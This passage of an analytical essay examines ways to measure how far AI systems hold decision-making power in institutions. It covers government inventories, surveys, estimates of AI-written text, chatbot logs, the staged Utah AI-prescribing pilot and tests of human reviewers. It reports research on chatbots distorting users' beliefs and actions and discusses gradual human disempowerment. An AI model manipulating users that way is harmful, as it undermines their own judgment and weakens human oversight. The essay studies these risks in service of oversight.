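The index would credit the power of AI systems to the people and organizations that shape them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead counts some AI systems as actors alongside people, the state and enterprises. It compares the four across five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control over information), narrative (shaping how people interpret information), authoritative and physical. Its table of the 20 combinations gives examples, such as voting as a form of people's authoritative power and autonomous purchasing as a form of AI's economic power. The table contains no scores either.

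Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count an entity as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. They say this is a claim about how institutions work, and doesn't require AI to be conscious or have legal rights. The test alone seems too loose, since a traffic light would pass it, but they narrow it by adding qualities such as opacity and being hard to remove from an institution.

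They describe a British government system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. The AI Power Disparity Index would presumably record this as the government's power over civil society, and perhaps also as a supplier's power over the government. The four-actor framework would attribute at least some of that power to AI. An analyst who used both could easily count the same power twice.

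The better choice depends on how closely the system follows its owner's wishes, which $q$ measures. If officials can predict what the system will do and change it when they disagree, $q$ is close to 1 and the power belongs to the state. Otherwise, listing AI separately shows power that the other approach would hide. The four-actor framework also has a cleaner category for people, because it assigns universities and nongovernmental organizations to whichever actor they most resemble in funding and accountability. If someone found a way to score the actors, the scores for enterprises and the state could be added together to compare organizations with individuals.

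### Whether to publish a single number

A single number is much easier to notice and remember than 72 entries. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, helped persuade governments to look beyond economic growth. US competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market, to help decide which mergers to examine. A published index also has explicit weights that critics can challenge, whereas a commentator who weighs the same evidence informally may never reveal their own.

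The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is a weak precedent, though, because the market shares it adds up are all in the same unit. An index of power has to combine votes, money, dependence and feelings, the problem Dahl thought had no valid solution. The AI Power Disparity Index proposal shares some of this doubt. It calls it futile to seek one absolute figure for an actor's total power and plans to publish separate profiles and pairwise comparisons, although its framework also allows the entries to be combined.

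A total can also hide important changes. If Arden's score for company votes fell by 20 points and its score for feeling heard rose by 20, its equally weighted index would stay at 50, even though individuals had lost actual votes and only felt more heard. Governments that wanted a better score would also have a reason to make people feel heard first, because a public relations campaign is easier than giving people a vote.

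These objections apply most strongly to rankings of countries. If an index tracked one country with fixed scales and weights, the same arbitrary choices would at least apply every year, so a large change would be worth investigating. The publishers would still need to release the separate indicators and show whether the trend holds under other reasonable weights.

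## Records of AI in institutional decisions

Most of the measures so far would give the same result whether a manager or software made an organization's decisions. To see the difference, researchers have to record where AI drafts, screens or decides inside organizations. Governments, statisticians and AI companies have started to publish relevant records, but most of these show how widely people use AI, not how much it decides.

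### What Kulveit and colleagues proposed to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggested metrics for the economy, the state and culture. The economic metrics include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces. For culture, they suggested tracking how much widely consumed content people still create.

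| Proposed metric | Nearest published data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys of managers about automated tools | A list of the decisions |
| Unsupervised AI spending | No public total | An agreed meaning of "unsupervised" |
| Complexity of legislation | Studies of the length and cross-references of statutes | Tests of what readers understand |
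| AI's role in law and policy | Government inventories of AI uses | The number and importance of the decisions |
| Human-made share of widely consumed content | Estimates of AI-written text | The size of each text's audience |

Unsupervised spending by AI is hard to define. Trading programs have bought and sold shares for decades without a person approving each order, so if they count as unsupervised AI, the total was enormous long before chatbots existed. But if an approved budget counts as supervision, the total excludes $10 million that an AI agent spends on advertising within a manager's limit.

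Legal complexity is easier to measure, but it isn't specific to AI. Daniel Martin Katz, Corinna Coupette and colleagues found in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) that federal statutes in the United States and Germany grew longer and more interconnected between 1994 and 2018, before language models could have written any of them. AI can also explain a complicated law to someone who couldn't follow it alone. That person understands more but relies on the explanation being right.

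The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators like these in one place. It depends on data that other people collect, and nobody seems to be collecting data on corporate decisions or unsupervised spending.

### Government inventories

US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies listed a total of 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

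Federal rules issued in 2025 also require agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This roughly separates AI that decides from AI that only helps with paperwork. But agencies must judge what counts as a "principal basis", and they have a reason to avoid the high-impact label because it brings extra duties. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, so the lists omit much of the security apparatus that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track.

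An inventory counts each use of AI once, whatever its size. One agency might list 40 chatbots that summarize meetings, while another lists a single system that rejects 200,000 benefit claims a year. The second agency has handed far more power to AI, despite its shorter list. If an agency merged two such claims systems into one, its count would fall even though AI was making as many decisions as before.

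The United Kingdom's standard for recording government algorithms requires departments to describe how a tool fits into a decision, how often they use it and what people review. If every department answered fully and updated its answers each year, researchers could estimate how many decisions AI drafts, screens or makes, instead of how many products the government has bought.

### Surveys of companies

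Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely with the question. Columbia SIPA (2026) reports that 88 percent of organizations use AI in some capacity, but that 81 percent say it has had no measurable impact. The US Census Bureau, whose sample includes many very small firms, found in 2025 that about a tenth of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. A company where one employee asks a chatbot to polish an email counts toward the 88 percent but perhaps not toward the tenth. Neither figure shows how many companies use AI to make decisions.

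For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked whether their firms used software to fully or partly automate tasks managers used to do, such as assigning work, monitoring workers and evaluating them. About 90 percent of US managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

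Those percentages cover a lot of ordinary software. A program that fills a shift schedule alphabetically would count, as would one that ranks employees for dismissal. The managers' worries are more revealing, with 28 percent saying it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a wrong decision and 27 percent saying they couldn't easily follow its logic. A manager who can't follow a tool's logic has little basis for overruling it, even if company policy gives the manager the final say.

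### Estimates of AI-written text

Researchers can also estimate AI use without asking anybody, because language models favour some words more than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of the sentences people write and 5 percent of those a model writes. If it appears in 1.8 percent of the sentences in a new batch of press releases, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of sentences from the model, then

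$$1.8 = 1 \times (1-\alpha) + 5 \times \alpha$$

and $\alpha$ is 0.2. With thousands of words instead of one, the estimate for the whole batch can be fairly precise, even though nobody can say which particular sentences came from AI.

Weixin Liang and colleagues used this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases, 18 percent in consumers' complaints about financial companies, 14 percent in United Nations press releases and just under 10 percent in small firms' job postings.

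Growth in detected AI writing seemed to level off in 2024. That may mean people had stopped adopting AI for writing, or that newer models' text had become harder to tell from human writing. The method also becomes less reliable as people pick up words that AI often uses, since its baseline for human writing comes from text written before ChatGPT.

Jenna Russell and colleagues later classified 186,000 US newspaper articles published in summer 2025, one at a time, and judged that AI had written at least part of about 9 percent of them. At three leading national newspapers, opinion pieces were several times more likely to contain AI text than news articles. This difference matters more for steering power than the overall figure, because opinion pages try to change what readers want.

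All these estimates measure AI's use in drafting, not in making decisions. AI may write an entire press release about a factory closure that the board took months to decide on. A manager could also write a letter without AI to explain a choice that software made.

### Delegation and collaboration in chatbot logs

AI companies have the most detailed records because they can see what people ask their systems to do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into delegated ones, in which the user hands over a task and takes the result, and collaborative ones, in which the user works through the task with Claude, learns from Claude or has it check a draft. In the January 2026 edition, 52 percent of consumer conversations were collaborative and 45 percent were delegated. Businesses that had connected their own software to Claude delegated tasks in about three quarters of their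 use.

The business figure better reflects what an organization does, but it gives every exchange the same weight. Translating a menu and choosing which of 400 applicants to interview each count as one delegated task. The sample also includes only one company's customers, who do an unusual amount of programming.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used similar logs to look for harm to users' own judgment. It covered about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The researchers used a privacy-preserving method to look for conversations that risked giving users a distorted picture of reality, pushing them toward value judgments that weren't really theirs, or leading them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

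BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that severe cases were rare, with distorted reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations and distorted action in 1 in 6,000, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in a sample of about 1.5 million. One of Anthropic's examples of distorted action is a user who sends a confrontational message exactly as the AI drafted it and may later regret it. The rates rose over time, and users rated these conversations more highly than others.

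The researchers measured potential for harm because a conversation log can't show what the user did afterward or would have done without the conversation. They also looked only at consumer conversations, many of them about private life, so the rates can't be read as a share of institutional decisions. A similar method might detect a chatbot pushing many people in the same political direction, but only if someone looked for that direction specifically.

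### What happens to jobs inside companies

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) drew attention in October to an MIT study of more than 20 companies, published that April in *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026). Armstrong and Shah interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at large employers in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate.

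Armstrong and Shah found that where companies introduced generative AI, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service representatives, for example, now watch a bot talk to customers instead of doing it themselves. The researchers compare this shift to the introduction of autopilots in the 1950s. Supervising can be absorbing and well paid, as in a nuclear power plant, or it can consist of checking AI-written text all day. The study found that the tools had no consistent effect on the skills jobs require and that employers had a lot of freedom in how they used them.

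One use they describe directly affects who influences decisions. Many projects require a worker to consult experts in several fields, and companies have begun to use AI to predict what those experts would say from their past writing. If a product manager used to ask a safety engineer about each new design and now asks a model of the engineer, the manager still makes the decision and the engineer still has a job. But the engineer no longer learns about each design or gets the chance to raise a new objection. This loss of influence would not appear in employment counts or logs of final decisions.

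The study reports no percentage that an index could use, and its sample wasn't random because it included only companies willing to discuss their AI projects. Google's Digital Future Initiative partly funded it. The study is better at showing what changes when a company adopts AI than how common those changes are.

### The Utah acne prescriptions

Utah authorized a pilot in October 2026 that is unusually well suited to comparing these measures, because it removes human review in publicly documented stages. In the pilot, an app run by Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment for it. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

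The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must stop or refer the case to a person if the patient is pregnant, has severe acne or is excluded under other rules.

For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

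| Measure | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed physician named as prescriber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilots on the state's public list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Physicians who must approve each prescription first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine physician reviews per 100 prescriptions | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Smallest group that can issue a prescription | The AI and two physicians | The AI | The AI |

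The first two rows would never show a change, because under a rule of formal authority a physician prescribes at every stage, and an inventory has one entry at every stage. The RAND metrics change at the second stage, when the physicians drop out of the minimal coalition, but not at the third. The number of reviews falls at both steps.

Dahl's M also captures both steps. If a physician in the first stage thinks a prescription is wrong, it doesn't go out, so the physician's M over that prescription is 1. In the second stage, the physician can correct it only after the patient has received it, up to a week later. In the third, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting no routine physician review. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong in ways that caused no obvious side effect, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time.

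The 95 percent target is weaker protection than it sounds when the number of cases is small. If physicians would disagree with the AI on 10 percent of cases in the long run, it would still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching the target on 100 cases. Disagreement also isn't always error, because two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient. Since two physicians judge each of the early cases independently, the state could publish how often they disagree with each other, so that readers can compare that rate with the AI's target.

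Organizations decided to let software prescribe acne cream, a decision that bears more on society's direction than the prescriptions themselves do. The Office of AI Policy can sign an agreement allowing such use only jointly with the head of the agency that regulates the profession. It consults the state's Medical Licensing Board, but the board has no veto. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the board urged the office to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions.

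The office says it met with the board to work through its concerns about the prescribing pilots. It also tightened the Doctronic agreement, so that physicians must now review 250 renewals in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total, before the AI can renew prescriptions in that group by itself. The board's letter probably didn't cause that change, since Fortune (2026) had already described a rule of 250 per group in January.

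### Why adoption is not the same as disempowerment

Most of the records above measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, objects that many proposed metrics don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building exactly what they want much faster. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among the open research questions.

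I think the objection is right, and splitting use into delegation and collaboration doesn't answer it. One tenant might delegate, telling an AI system to write an appeal against a rent increase, then reading the result and sending it. Another might collaborate, spending an hour discussing whether to appeal, and let the AI talk her out of it. Only the tenant who delegated got her way.

The post suggests looking at whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best of the results. One reader added that a piano gives a composer more power than direct control over sound waves would, even though direct control would allow every possible piece of music.

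Predictability is fairly easy to test. A benefits office could show its staff 50 real cases and ask them to guess the software's ruling on each before seeing it. Staff who guess 45 correctly at least know what they are approving. If they guess only 28, when coin flips would average 25, they can't be steering the system in any useful sense, although they might still catch its worst mistakes. Even staff who predict the rulings well may have no power to change them.

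### Override rates and planted errors

Boudreaux's suggestion of tracking how often people override AI runs into the ambiguity that a low rate can mean either a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Planting errors can resolve much of it. Let $e$ be the fraction of AI decisions that a reviewer ought to reject, and $d$ the fraction of those that the reviewer catches. If reviewers rarely reject a good decision, the override rate is

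$$O = e \times d$$

Three very different offices can have the same override rate.

| AI decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 19% |

To tell them apart, an auditor could slip 100 decisions with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 20, then $d$ is about 0.2, and an override rate of 1 percent implies that about 5 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners check.

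Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time, according to Fortune. That is impressive if the clinicians decided independently. But if they saw the AI's answer first and caught only a fifth of its errors, the same figure could mean an error rate of 4 percent. The match rate alone is not enough to tell which is true. Utah requires outside auditors to stress-test the safeguards in its newer pilots, but this does not test the physicians who review the software.

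The auditor has to think of the planted errors, so the test covers mistakes that people already expect. Somebody also has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient or claimant. Another reader of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* pointed out that oversight also fails for institutional reasons. A reviewer may spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to an office that takes months to respond. An audit should also record how many of the reviewers' objections changed the result, and how quickly.

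### Time, interviews and taking the work back

Institutions can easily record how long people spend on each review, and a very short time shows that the reviewer did not examine the case. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments for routine care. Doctors formally made all those decisions, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are less informative, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

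Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a position paper, summarized by EconoTimes, that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may make people pay less attention. An auditor could test this by planting the same kinds of errors at the beginning and end of a shift. If reviewers catch 80 percent in the first hour and 30 percent in the eighth, the number of approvals per day matters more than the official rule that a person approves everything.

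Interviews can uncover changes that no log would contain, such as colleagues no longer consulting an engineer. But they are slow, and people inside a company have reasons to describe its AI projects favourably. Asking people whether they feel disempowered is cheaper but more likely to mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a satisfaction survey could give better scores to the uses of AI that disempower people more.

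The last test is whether people could take the work back from AI. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that long automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it, and there is some evidence of this from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

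An organization could run such a test deliberately by switching off its AI for a day and comparing the speed and quality of the work with an earlier baseline. This would measure dependence in Emerson's sense, applied to the organization's need for AI instead of people. The results would need careful interpretation, because an office might fail the test if its staff have lost their skills or if it simply has too few staff. In either case, the managers' formal right to switch the system off would give them much less control than it appears to.

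### When individuals gain abilities

AI use can also raise individuals' share of steering power. Someone who could never afford a lawyer, a programmer or a research assistant can now get much of the same help for the price of a subscription. One example is the consumer complaints in Liang and colleagues' data, which individuals write, usually against a bank or a credit bureau. AI use in these complaints was about 20 percent in areas with less education and 17 percent elsewhere. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that complaints of this kind were more likely to win relief from the company when AI had probably helped to write them.

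In the Utah pilot, physicians lose a decision, but patients can get a prescription without an office visit, through a service that starts at $4.99 a month. A measure that counted only decisions made by people would record a loss and miss the benefit to patients.

Organizations can buy AI too, so its effect on individuals' share of power depends on whether it adds a similar amount to each side or multiplies what each already has. For example, if a tenant can put 1 hour of legal work into a dispute and the landlord 9, the tenant supplies 10 percent of the total. If AI gives each side the equivalent of 10 extra hours, the tenant supplies 11 hours out of 30, or 37 percent. If AI instead makes every hour five times as productive, the tenant has the equivalent of 5 hours and the landlord 45, so the tenant's share stays at 10 percent.

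Court records could show whether AI helps individuals or organizations more in lawsuits. Researchers could track how often people without lawyers win against organizations, compare similar cases from before and after AI help became common, and ask a sample of both sides what tools they used. They would have to account for easier filing bringing weaker cases to court, which could lower the win rate even if AI helped every individual who would have sued anyway.
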